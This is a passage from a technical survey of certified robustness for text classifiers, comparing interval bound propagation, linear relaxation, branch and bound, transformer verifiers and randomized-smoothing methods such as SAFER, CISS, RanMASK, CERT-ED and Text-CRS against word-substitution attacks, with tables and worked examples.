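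*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper on certified training, restates the conclusion that training raises tightness only when it uses IBP's bounds. The COLT result suggests that this is slightly too strong. COLT does not use IBP's bounds, yet its networks were eight or nine times as tight as the adversarially trained ones, though still much looser than the IBP-trained ones.

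Mao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why IBP training helps. They prove that a small training step does not reduce tightness if it reduces the extra loss that IBP adds to the loss on unchanged inputs. The proof covers only deep linear networks with the same tightness for every input and output, and it assumes that changing the weights changes IBP's intervals by a sufficiently larger proportion than the exact ones. These assumptions are strong, so the measurements are better evidence about practical networks.

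Wang and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. If the layer is wide enough and the permitted changes are small enough, IBP training will very probably reach a point where IBP certifies every training example, so certified and robust accuracy are equal on the training set. Their proof gives no guarantee for larger changes, however wide the network.

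All the tightness measurements come from image classifiers, so applying them to text is an inference. The algebra carries over because text classifiers use the same kinds of layers once they have turned words into embeddings, though the numbers may differ. In typical image experiments, only about 1% of units switch on or off within the permitted range. A word swap jumps from one embedding to another and could switch many more, which would make the shortcut for measuring tightness less accurate.

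Zhang and colleagues' LSTM results fit the same explanation. In the three tests with two general kinds of edit, the bound gap was over 60 points after HotFlip training but under 9 after training on the verifier's bounds. The architecture and verifier were the same, so the difference must come from the weights. Training on the bounds may have increased tightness, reduced the effect of each edit, or both.

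### How the budget disappears after the first layer

IBP also stops enforcing the budget when Huang and colleagues switch from the simplex to separate intervals after the first layer. They do not report how much this loosens the bounds, but a simple example based on their equations gives a rough idea.

Suppose a text has 20 replaceable words and an attacker can swap up to three of them. Each word has its own hidden unit, which is always active and reads only that word. Swapping a word raises its unit's output by 0.1. The next layer adds up all 20 outputs, so three swaps can raise the total by at most 0.3.

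For each swap, the simplex has a corner that triples the swap's effect, so a unit's output rises by 0.3 at its own corner and stays the same at the others. Each unit's upper limit is therefore 0.3 above its original value. The next layer adds the 20 upper limits, which allows a total rise of 6, or 20 times the true maximum. If the layer averages them instead, both figures shrink by the same factor, so the ratio is still 20.

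Here the simplex gives a looser bound than the box, which ignores the budget. The box limits each unit to a rise of 0.1, so the total rises by at most 2.

The loss is smaller when each hidden unit reads several words, as in Huang and colleagues' film-review classifiers, whose filters cover five words at a time. A text of 20 words has 16 such windows. Suppose a swap raises the output of every window that contains it by 0.1. Three swaps near the middle of the text affect five windows each, so the total can rise by at most 1.5. The simplex and IBP allow a rise of 0.3 in each of the 16 windows, or 4.8 in total, which is 3.2 times the true maximum. For a text of 200 words, the same calculation gives 58.8, or 39 times the true maximum. Real filters respond differently to each position in the window, so these ratios are only illustrative.

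In these examples, the ratio depends on the length of the text and the width of the filters. Training cannot change either of these, but it can reduce the effect of each swap. Return to the 20 units that read one word each, and suppose that the margin is 1 minus the average rise in their outputs. If each swap raises a unit's output by s, then

true lowest margin = 1 − 0.15s

IBP's lower limit = 1 − 3s

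The prediction is robust for any s below about 6.7, but IBP can certify it only if s is below 0.33.

Adversarial training gains little from reducing s that far. When s falls from 1 to 0.1, the loss under the worst attack falls only from 0.36 to 0.32, while IBP's worst-case loss falls from 2.13 to 0.40. Unlike in the subtracting network, the change that helps certification also lowers the attack loss.

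Huang and colleagues' results on news stories suggest that training can make up for the lost budget. The training stories were up to 300 characters long, so many windows shared the same budget, yet IBP certified nearly all of the IBP-trained classifier's robust predictions.

### Synonyms that are far apart

Huang and colleagues tested whether their bounds were loose because synonyms had distant embeddings. For their word-level classifier, they used GloVe, a set of pretrained vectors with 300 numbers per word, and kept these vectors fixed during training. Synonyms are not always close together in GloVe. If a word's substitutes are far away, the simplex covers a large region and the intervals are already wide after the first layer.

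They repeated the experiments with counter-fitted vectors, which are GloVe vectors adjusted so that synonyms are closer together and antonyms further apart. The word pairs used for the adjustment come from the paraphrase database PPDB and the dictionary WordNet.

IBP certified substantially more predictions with these vectors, especially for budgets of one to three swaps. The largest increase was 33.2 percentage points, for a classifier with no robust training and a budget of one swap. Much of the looseness in its bounds must therefore have come from the embeddings it started with.

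The new vectors also made the classifiers more robust, so not all of this increase came from tighter bounds. In the earlier results, the ordinary classifier with GloVe was robust on 69.8% of sentences under three swaps, and so on at least that many under one. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, which was 84.8% with GloVe and slightly lower with the new vectors. Robust accuracy under one swap therefore rose by at most 15 points, so at least 18 of the 33.2 points must have come from a smaller bound gap.

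The benefit might be smaller with another list of synonyms. Huang and colleagues took the attacker's permitted swaps from PPDB, which also supplied word pairs for counter-fitting, so the vectors may have been especially close for the words the attacker could swap.

Moving synonyms closer reduces the exact radius r but does not necessarily change the tightness τ. If all the distances halved and the weights stayed the same, the exact interval and IBP's interval would both halve. IBP could then certify more predictions, even though its intervals would still be too wide by the same factor.

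### How much each cause explains

The counter-fitting experiment gives the most direct evidence for text, because it changed the embeddings and measured the effect on certified accuracy. The evidence for cancelling weights is mostly mathematical or from images, but the effect on image classifiers was very large. The lost budget follows from Huang and colleagues' method, though its size in their trained models is unknown.

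Losing track of the edit budget cannot fully explain the loose bounds. Zhang and colleagues' verifier tracks the number of edits throughout the text, yet it certified very few of the HotFlip-trained LSTMs' predictions in most tests.

Network depth cannot be the whole explanation either. The film-review classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained on adversarial word swaps have only one convolutional layer, followed by averaging and a linear layer, yet IBP failed to certify most of their predictions.

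In these shallow classifiers, the first layer's bounds are the tightest possible for each hidden unit over the simplex. The bounds on the averaging and linear layers would also be exact if the hidden units could vary independently. All the looseness therefore comes from the extra points in the simplex and from treating the units as independent. With 100 filters at many positions in the text, treating them as independent can miss many paths whose effects cancel, and can fail to enforce the budget across units.

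Depth probably matters more for LSTMs, but it also affected the image classifiers that Mao, Müller and colleagues trained with IBP. In networks with 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers, then rose again. They think it rose because the deepest networks needed stronger constraints to keep the bounds usable, and that these constraints reduced accuracy.

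A network with low tightness can still be robust. At the smaller radius, the IBP-R network had a tightness of 0.033 and a certified accuracy of 62.0%, while the IBP-trained network had a tightness of 0.803 and a certified accuracy of 51.3%. When Mao and colleagues widened each hidden layer of an IBP-trained digit classifier from 100 to 400 units, its tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803, but its certified accuracy on the training images rose from 67.7% to 79.9%.

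The *CTBENCH* experiments of Mao and colleagues show a similar pattern across certified training methods. When the permitted input changes were small, methods with lower tightness had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. When the input changes were larger, the relationship was less clear and all the networks were much tighter. These certificates came from a precise verifier. IBP alone needs either high tightness or very small changes in the output to certify robustness.

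However, even a more precise verifier can fail on attack-trained networks. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained digit classifier kept 98.97% accuracy under a strong attack, but a complete verifier, limited to 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten images tested. Ten images are a small sample, and a prediction may be robust even if the verifier runs out of time.

One likely reason is that many hidden units can switch on or off within the permitted range, and a complete verifier may have to consider the possible combinations separately. Adversarial training left far fewer of these units than ordinary training did, but IBP training left fewer still. In one comparison on the digits, an adversarially trained network had about three times as many as an IBP-trained one.

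## Can a more precise verifier certify the same model?

Whether a prediction can be certified depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a more precise verifier may certify predictions that IBP cannot, without retraining. When the text is short and few swaps are allowed, checking every allowed combination of swaps already gives an exact answer.

### Checking every text

The table gives the size of the largest perturbation set in Huang and colleagues' test data, counting the original text.

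| Test set | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, typos | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, typos | 722 | 260,282 | not checked |

Each letter has one permitted replacement, so the counts for typos depend only on how many ways there are to choose the letters. For a sentence with 205 alterable letters and a budget of three, the count is

1 + 205 + (205 × 204)/2 + (205 × 204 × 203)/6 = 1,436,026

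A fourth typo would raise this count to about 73 million, and a sixth to about 99 billion. For the longest news story, even a third would raise it to about 62 million. Huang and colleagues found exhaustive checking infeasible beyond three typos for reviews, two typos for news stories, and five synonym swaps. IBP takes only about two forward passes at any of these budgets.

A small number of texts with very large perturbation sets account for much of the computation. A practical verifier could therefore run IBP first, then enumerate the variants of any text that IBP fails to certify and whose perturbation set is small enough. This saves little computation on an attack-trained model, because IBP fails to certify most of its predictions. Robust predictions also take the longest to verify, because enumeration can stop at the first variant that changes the prediction but must check every variant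 to prove robustness.

### Replacing intervals with lines

IBP stores two numbers for each unit, so it loses the information that two units depend on the same word. Linear relaxation instead stores two linear formulas that bound the unit's value from below and above.

Affine layers need no approximation, since they are already linear. For a rectified linear unit whose input z lies between l and u, there are three cases:

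- If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and its output is exactly z.
- If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and its output is exactly 0.
- Otherwise the unit may be on or off, and its output lies between the lines αz and u(z − l)/(u − l), where the verifier may choose any slope α from 0 to 1.

The verifier substitutes these formulas into one another, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the embeddings that is never above the margin. If that function's minimum over the permitted inputs is positive, the verifier certifies the prediction.

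In the subtracting network from the previous section, both hidden units are always on, so the substitution gives (x + 2) − (x + 2) + 0.5 = 0.5. The x terms cancel and the bound is exact, whereas IBP's lower limit was −1.5.

Linear relaxation can also be exact when units switch on and off. In an earlier example, e was between −1 and 1, and the margin was 1.5 minus the sum of max(0, e) and max(0, −e). The upper lines for these two units are (1 + e)/2 and (1 − e)/2, which add up to 1, so the lower limit on the margin is 0.5, the true minimum. IBP gave a lower limit of −0.5.

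The method can also enforce the budget of δ swaps. In a linear function of the embeddings, each word contributes separately, so the verifier can calculate how much the worst substitute at each position lowers the function, then add up the δ largest drops. In the previous section's example, with 20 one-word units and a budget of three swaps, this gives the true maximum rise of 0.3, compared with 6 for the simplex followed by IBP. The method also uses only real words, so it avoids the corners of the box that match no word.

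It can still fail when errors in the lines add up. Suppose x is between −1 and 1 and the margin is

max(0, x) − max(0, x) + 0.4

The margin is always 0.4. To bound it from below, the verifier uses the lower line for the first term and the upper line for the second, which gives αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.4. With α equal to 0 or 1, the minimum is −0.6, no better than IBP. The best choice, α = 0.5, raises the minimum to −0.1, which is still too low to certify robustness.

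### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound can certify the prediction in this example. It splits the problem into two cases, one where x is at least 0 and one where x is at most 0. In the first case both units are on and equal to x, and in the second both are off. The lines are exact in both cases, so the verifier gets a lower limit of 0.4, which is enough to certify the prediction.

In a larger network, the verifier computes a bound for the whole problem, picks a unit that may be on or off, and bounds each case separately. It drops any case with a positive bound and keeps splitting the others. If it finds a permitted input with a negative margin, it stops and returns it as a counterexample. For networks of rectified linear units, this process always reaches an answer after enough splits.

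Each undecided unit can double the number of cases to check, so ten units allow up to 1,024 combinations. Good bounds rule out many combinations early, but this is not guaranteed. Huang and colleagues' word-level review classifier has 100 filters, so a 20-word sentence with 16 windows gives 1,600 hidden units. If only 50 were undecided, the worst case would be about 10¹⁵ combinations, far more than the 5,136 texts in the largest perturbation set for three synonyms. Checking every text can therefore be the faster exact method when the perturbation budget is small.

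Branch and bound is also complete only for the region it searches. Over the box in the earlier two-word example, it would correctly report a failure at (1, 1), which is not a word. To determine whether the model is robust to actual word swaps, the verifier must also split on which word appears at each position.

### Recurrent networks

An LSTM multiplies its memory by gates, so a verifier needs planes as well as lines to bound the result. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented *POPQORN*, which they believed was the first verifier to guarantee a measure of robustness for recurrent networks. It bounds each activation and each product above and below with linear functions, then works backwards from the output to the input words.

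The verifier considers every point within a distance ε of a word's embedding, a region called a ball, instead of a list of substitutes. It searches for the largest ε that it can certify. Ko and colleagues argue that measuring how hard it is to fool a classifier by changing a single word is especially important, because the least noticeable attacks on text change few words.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduced PROVER, which certified significantly larger changes than POPQORN on the same LSTMs. That comparison used image classifiers that read a picture as a sequence of pieces, so it is only indirect evidence about text classifiers.

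### Transformers of one to three layers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* provides a direct comparison between IBP and linear relaxation on the same text models. Its simplest new ingredient is a pair of planes for the products in attention. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

The right-hand side is linear, so the verifier can pass it through later layers. A similar argument gives an upper plane.

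The experiments used classifiers with one, two or three transformer layers, trained from scratch on SST and on Yelp, a set of customer reviews. An attacker could move one word's embedding by up to ε. For comparison, the researchers replaced that word with every other word in the vocabulary and measured the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The true robust radius cannot be larger than this distance. The table shows Euclidean distances, averaged over positions and ten test sentences.

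| Dataset and layers | Radius certified by IBP | Radius certified by linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

On SST, linear relaxation certified a radius about 1,700 times as large as IBP's for a one-layer transformer and about 260 million times as large for a three-layer one. The models were the same, so the whole difference came from the verifier. IBP's tiny radii therefore gave almost no information about how robust these transformers were.

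The more precise verifier still did worse on deeper models. As the number of layers rose from one to three, its certified radius fell from 69% to 29% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word on SST, and from 48% to 7% on Yelp. The remaining gap may not be entirely due to the verifier's looseness, because a closer point that isn't a word may also change the label. The exact percentages are uncertain because each model was tested on only ten sentences.

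The researchers removed the variance term from layer normalization, a rescaling step inside transformers. This tightened the bounds with little effect on clean accuracy. They also left out large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

### More precise methods for transformers

Later verifiers keep more of the relationships inside an attention layer. DeepT (Bonaert and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes, which describe each unit as a central value plus multiples of shared variables. Terms that two units share can then cancel, much as in linear relaxation. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes another DeepT technique, which requires softmax weights to add up to 1. This excludes the impossible case in the earlier attention example, where both weights were 0.73.

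*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the planes for products. Each product of x and y has two valid lower planes, one that touches it along the lower limits of x and y and one that touches it along the upper limits. Any weighted average of the two is also valid.

The weights can greatly affect the lower bound. Suppose x and y both equal t, which lies between −1 and 1, so their product is t². The two lower planes become −2t − 1 and 2t − 1, and each can fall as low as −3. Weighting them equally gives −1 for every t, which is below the true minimum of 0 but much better than either plane alone.

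Liu and colleagues tested one verifier that picks a plane by a simple rule and another that adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower limit on the margin, stopping when that limit becomes positive. They used ten models trained on SST and Yelp: eight with one to six layers and two versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Each model had 140 verification tasks, each allowing one word to move within a ball.

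With one layer, the new methods did about as well as the 2020 linear relaxation. With six layers, the optimized planes certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large, and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. The optimization took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long as the older method. For the six-layer SST model, the average time per task rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

A transformer can be verified exactly if its attention uses simpler functions. Liu and colleagues describe work that replaces softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function, and turns verification into an optimization problem that a solver can solve exactly. This approach is limited to smaller models than linear relaxation can handle.

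### An exact answer for a single attention head

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head computes its own weighted average of information from the words. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the exact worst case for one head is easy to compute when the attacker chooses from a list of substitutes at each position.

Let sⱼ be the head's score for word j and hⱼ the value that the word contributes in the direction of interest. The output is Σ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ). To find out whether any permitted text can push it above some number λ, the algorithm checks whether

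Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ)

can be positive. The scores compare each word with the query, the word at the position whose output the head is computing. If the query is fixed, each term depends on only one other word, so the algorithm can pick the worst substitute at each position separately. It narrows down λ by repeating the test, and then repeats the whole search for each permitted query word.

For a 200-word text with nine choices at each position, including the original word, this requires about 16,000 scores, although the text has about 10¹⁹¹ variants.

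Replacing the lists with boxes makes the problem NP-hard, even for two words. Ataei also proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always bound the output to within 1/200 of its range when the scores can vary by a moderate amount. Fast verifiers that enclose words in boxes therefore cannot always avoid loose bounds, however well their designers choose the lines.

The exact method does not yet certify a classifier because, after the first layer, the input at each position depends on many words and no longer comes from a short list of separate choices. For more general regions, Ataei gives an approximate method that bounds attention scores and word values together. Verifiers that bound one operation at a time add up worst cases that may not be able to occur together. On every head of the language model GPT-2 small, the joint method gave tighter bounds than linear relaxation, typically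 by a factor of 4 to 20. The test changed each head's input vectors and did not measure the robustness of the whole model.

### Why one-word certificates do not cover every synonym swap

The whole-transformer results above cover one or two words, while Jia and colleagues allowed swaps at every position. Certifying each word separately does not cover swaps made together. For example, if the margin is 1 and each of ten swaps lowers it by 0.15, the prediction stays correct after any one swap but changes after all ten.

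Linear relaxation can cover several words at once, but the certified radius shrinks. For balls of radius ε, its lower limit has the form

margin formula at the original text − ε × (sum of the sensitivities of the changed words)

If the model is equally sensitive to every word, allowing t words to change divides the certified radius by t. The results in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* roughly match this. On SST, the average radius for two words was 0.229 with one layer and 0.083 with three, about half the one-word radii, although the two-word tests used shorter sentences. For 20 words, dividing the one-word radii by 20 would give about 0.023 and 0.009. These radii would probably still be too large, because the lines fit less closely when more words vary.

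A ball may also describe synonym swaps poorly. A certificate with a radius of 0.173 does not cover a synonym at a distance of 0.4, even if that synonym is harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word may contain few other meaningful words, and suggest combining their verifier with regions built to contain real alternatives. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls the mismatch between verified regions and actual sentences the embedding gap. It proposes measuring this gap by generating altered sentences automatically and testing how well the verified regions cover them.

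### Evidence on attack-trained text models

There is little direct evidence on how much these methods would help with attack-trained text models. The closest test is Zhang and colleagues' work on HotFlip-trained LSTMs, where ARC usually certified very few predictions. But ARC uses intervals for the LSTM's internal state, so these results do not show how many predictions linear relaxation could certify on the same models.

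There is reason to expect a more precise verifier to certify more predictions, because many of those that ARC could not certify were robust. Adversarial training may also reduce the true effect of each swap without making IBP's intervals tight. IBP's bounds may not reflect this reduction at all, but a verifier that allows opposing effects to cancel can use it to certify predictions.

*NLP Verification* notes that earlier work used robust training to make regions of embedding space easier to verify. It treats why this helped as an open question. Training on any kind of adversarial example might have helped, in which case attacks within simple balls would work about as well. Or the benefit might have come from choosing examples and regions that reflect the meaning of sentences.

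In Mao and colleagues' experiments on digits, adversarial training reduced the number of undecided units, which should make branch and bound easier. But their complete verifier still certified none of the few images they tried.

Even a perfectly precise verifier can close only the bound gap. If an attack missed a variant that the model misclassifies, a complete verifier could find it, but certifying the prediction would require a different model.

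## Can a vote over random substitutions provide the guarantee instead?

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing network. The new classifier makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the network on each copy and returns the label with the most votes. If a word swap barely changes the mix of random copies, it can barely change the vote. The proof uses only the network's outputs, so it also works for networks too deep for IBP.

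In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) applied this idea to synonym swaps. They trained their networks with random augmentation, which had left Jia and colleagues' convolutional film-review classifier with a certified accuracy of 0.3%. With a vote added, a convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 81.16% on IMDB reviews, again with no limit on the number of swaps. The two experiments used different synonym lists, but the result shows that a method using random augmentation can certify most predictions.

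### How SAFER bounds the vote

SAFER uses two sets of words for each word in the text. The substitution set contains the synonyms an attacker may use. The other, which we call the noise set, contains the words that may appear in the random copies. To build it, Ye and colleagues link each word to its synonyms, then to their synonyms and so on. The noise set is the 100 words in this group that are closest to the original word, or the whole group if it has fewer than 100.

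To make each copy, SAFER independently replaces every word with one drawn uniformly from its noise set. A word with a full set of 100 words therefore keeps its original form in 1% of copies.

If an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", the copies draw from the noise set of "movie" at that position. If the two words belong to a linked group of fewer than 100 words, their noise sets are identical, so the swap doesn't affect the vote. In a larger group, the sets may overlap only partly.

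For the word at position i, let oᵢ be the smallest share of its noise set that also belongs to the noise set of a permitted substitute. If the attacker may swap all L words, the original and altered texts have at least this share of their possible copies in common:

o₁ × o₂ × ⋯ × o_L

Let d be 1 minus this product. In the worst case, the network labels all the copies that only the original text can produce correctly, and gives all the copies that only the altered text can produce to the strongest rival class. The correct class then loses a vote share of d and the rival gains d. The prediction is safe if

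correct class's vote share − rival's vote share − 2d > 0

With a budget of R swaps, the product includes only the R smallest overlaps.

The exact vote shares would require far too many copies, so SAFER estimates them from a random sample of n copies. It then subtracts an allowance for sampling error:

2√((ln(1/α) + ln C) / 2n)

Here C is the number of classes and α is the accepted chance of error. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 copies and α = 0.01, which gives an allowance of 0.046 for two classes.

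### A worked certificate

Suppose the network labels 4,850 of the 5,000 copies of a film review correctly, so the vote shares are 0.97 and 0.03. Some of the review's words have an overlap of 0.98, and the rest have an overlap of 1.

| | 10 words with overlap 0.98 | 40 words with overlap 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in vote shares | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Largest shift, d | 0.183 | 0.554 |
| Difference minus 2d | 0.574 | −0.169 |
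| After the sampling allowance | 0.528 | −0.215 |
| Verdict | certified | not verified |

With 10 such words, the correct class needs only about 71% of the votes. Even a unanimous vote can support at most 32 such words, so it would fail the test with 40.

This test is sound, apart from the chance of a sampling error, but incomplete. A network that labels every text positive gets a unanimous vote, and no swap can change its prediction. SAFER still could not certify that prediction for a review in which 40 words each have an overlap of 0.98. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone, because some network with the same shares attains the worst case. Smoothing therefore also has a bound gap, though its size does not depend on the network's depth or weights.

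### What the certificate covers and what it costs

The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, not to the network inside it. It can hold even if the network mislabels a permitted variant or the unchanged text, as long as the network labels enough random copies correctly.

The guarantee is also statistical. With α = 0.01, SAFER has at most a 1% chance of drawing an unlucky sample and certifying a text that doesn't meet the condition. A deployed system must also estimate the vote by sampling, so it can return the wrong label when the vote is close.

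SAFER runs the network 5,000 times to certify one text, while IBP takes the equivalent of about two runs. Ye and colleagues needed 6.25 million runs to test 1,250 film reviews. Every prediction also needs a vote, even without a certificate, although a smaller sample may be enough.

Larger noise sets make the vote more stable, but they also make it harder for the correct label to win because the copies resemble the original less. Ye and colleagues measured this tradeoff on IMDB with a convolutional network.

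| Largest noise set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 words | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With 1,000 words, SAFER certified nearly every prediction that was correct on the unchanged text, but far fewer predictions were correct.

### Is smoothing better than IBP?

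SAFER's best certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%, using BERT. An ordinary BERT classifier was 91% accurate on clean text, but only 20.1% accurate under the TextFooler attack. SAFER's 87.35% is not directly comparable to the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified with IBP, because the substitution sets differ. When Ye and colleagues retrained the IBP models on SAFER's sets, Jia and colleagues' method certified 79.74%.

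In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) made the opposite comparison, testing SAFER and IBP on Jia and colleagues' substitution sets without the language-model filter that had removed implausible swaps in the original tests. They also tested their own method, CISS, which combines IBP with smoothing.

| Method and network, IMDB | Certified, SAFER's sets | Certified, Jia and colleagues' sets |
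|---|---|---|
| IBP, convolutional | 79.74% | 68.60% |
| SAFER, convolutional | 81.16% | not given |
| SAFER, BERT | 87.35% | 69.20% |
| CISS, BERT | not given | 76.45% |

SAFER's lead over IBP shrinks from 7.6 points to 0.6 when the substitution sets change. On Yelp reviews, SAFER scored 80.63% and IBP 83.81%. Zhao and colleagues also required 99.9% confidence, while Ye and colleagues required 99%, but the change of sets probably matters more. Zhao and colleagues describe Jia and colleagues' sets as more complicated than SAFER's and argue that SAFER's noise connects many unrelated words, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

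Much of SAFER's lead on its own sets came from the larger network. With the same type of convolutional network, it was ahead by only 1.4 points, or about 18 of the 1,250 reviews. But smoothing's ability to use a larger network is a real advantage. When Zhao and colleagues tried IBP on BERT, the bounds were too loose to give a usable result.

### Other ways to certify synonym swaps

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) presents WordDP, a defense against an attacker who can replace up to L words with synonyms. It adapts differential privacy, which protects people's records in a database by adding randomness to a calculation, so that changing one record barely alters the distribution of results. WordDP treats the sentence as the database and each word as a record.

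If the privacy parameter is ε, a permitted attack can raise or lower the average score of a class by a factor of at most e^ε. WordDP certifies a prediction if the top class's average score is more than e^(2ε) times that of any other class. With two classes, the top score must exceed 0.73 when ε = 0.5 and 0.88 when ε = 1. A larger ε makes certification harder, but a very small ε reduces accuracy.

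Wang, Tang and colleagues report that WordDP is more than 30 times as fast at inference as the best earlier certified method. However, its guarantee covers only a fixed number of swaps from known synonym lists. It also assumes that all the words in a synonym group have the same list of substitutes, which is not true of the nearest-neighbour sets that Jia and colleagues used.

CISS randomizes an internal vector instead of the words. A shallow convolutional network first turns the text into this vector, and IBP bounds how far any combination of permitted swaps can move it. CISS then adds Gaussian noise (random numbers that follow a bell curve) to the vector, and BERT classifies each noisy copy.

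If the correct class wins a share p of the votes, the winner stays the same as long as the vector moves no further than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, the vector may move by up to 2.33. CISS certifies the prediction if IBP's bound on the movement is smaller than that. IBP has to cover only the shallow part of the model, not BERT.

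CISS certified 76.45% of the IMDB reviews, and its accuracy under an attack based on ASCC was 78.29%, so the attack gap and bound gap add up to only 1.8 points. But CISS needs about 30,000 noisy copies of each text, and its guarantee applies only to the substitution sets that IBP covers.

### Allowing any word, but only a few changes

RanMASK, a 2023 method, hides a random selection of words in each copy of the text. Most copies hide the few words that an attacker changed, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker can substitute any words. The defender therefore doesn't have to know the attacker's synonyms, an assumption that Bouri and colleagues criticise. But the certificate covers only substitutions, so inserting a single word invalidates it.

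Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the guarantee to insertions and deletions by deleting random words instead of masking them. If each copy drops 90% of its words and the attacker has replaced two, 81% of the copies contain neither replacement. For a deletion rate of p, the number of certified edits is

r = ⌊log_p(1 − (a − b)/2)⌋

Here a is a lower limit on the top class's vote share, b is an upper limit on the runner-up's, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a deletion rate of 90% and limits of 0.95 and 0.05, CERT-ED certifies five edits. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most six, so certifying more requires deleting more words.

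The tests used RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, with 5,000 copies per text and 95% confidence. Each entry for a smoothed model below gives clean accuracy, then the median number of certified changes. RanMASK certifies only substitutions, while CERT-ED certifies edits of any kind.

| Texts | Words hidden or deleted | Ordinary RoBERTa | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 94.84% | 93.91%, 2 | 93.33%, 2 |
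| IMDB | 90% | 93.47% | 86.87%, 2 | 88.26%, 2 |
| Spam emails | 90% | 98.02% | 97.65%, 6 | 97.81%, 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 90% | 99.16% | 97.91%, 6 | 98.28%, 6 |
| SatNews, unreliable news | 95% | 94.22% | 90.10%, 7 | 92.07%, 8 |

CERT-ED's highest median in the table is eight edits, on news stories averaging 385 words. For film reviews, the median is only two. Classifying a review from a tenth of its words is hard, and the label may depend on a few words. Deleting more words can raise the median. On spam emails, it reached 10 edits at a deletion rate of 95% and 25 at 99%, although clean accuracy fell to 84.19% at the higher rate. Certification took an average of 3.3 seconds per review for CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds for RanMASK.

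Attacks can make many more changes than these certificates cover. On a sample of 1,000 film reviews, TextFooler reduced CERT-ED's accuracy from 87.9% to 54.0%. Ordinary RoBERTa did much worse under attack, at 8.0%, although the test counted an attack as failed if it took more than ten minutes.

Allowing any word also makes it more likely that a permitted change alters the correct label. Adding "not" to "this film is good" takes one edit, and a certificate for that sentence would guarantee that the classifier's prediction stays the same after that edit. Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective. Their method makes more sense for spam, where a few new words rarely turn an unwanted message into a wanted one.

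### Reordering, insertion and deletion in Text-CRS

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of noise for each of four operations: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. For substitution, the random copies use close synonyms more often than distant ones. For the other three, it also shuffles the words.

On IMDB with BERT, Text-CRS reached a certified accuracy of 89.6% for synonym swaps, compared with 86.4% for SAFER and 84.8% for CISS. The test covered 500 reviews, so the lead over SAFER is 16 reviews. Zhang, Hong and colleagues used SAFER's synonym sets, which probably explains why CISS did better here than in its own paper.

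Text-CRS measures an attack by adding up how far down each word's list of synonyms the substitute lies. The closest synonym counts as one step and the fourth closest as four. At the noise level behind the 89.6% result, even a unanimous vote from all 100,000 random copies would certify only about 89 steps, fewer than one for each of the 215 words in an average review. The result therefore does not mean that 89.6% of reviews can withstand a swap at every position. The comparison with SAFER and CISS sets no minimum number of steps, and certified accuracy falls as the required number rises.

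The certificates for insertion and deletion have a more serious limitation. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that, for any text longer than two words, Text-CRS cannot guarantee robustness to the deletion or insertion of even one arbitrary word. Text-CRS adds up how far all the words move, and the largest total it can certify is the length of the text. Deleting the first word of a 100-word text moves the other 99 words one place each and the empty slot 99 places to the end, for a total of 198. Text-CRS can cover some deletions near the end, where fewer words move. Its 91.4% certified accuracy for deletion on IMDB therefore doesn't mean that 91.4% of reviews are safe against any single deletion.

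### Would adversarial training help the vote?

Random augmentation improves a network's average performance over random variants. Certifying an ordinary classifier requires it to be correct on every variant, but the result of a vote depends on the average. If the network misclassifies one random copy in a million, the error accounts for only a millionth of the vote.

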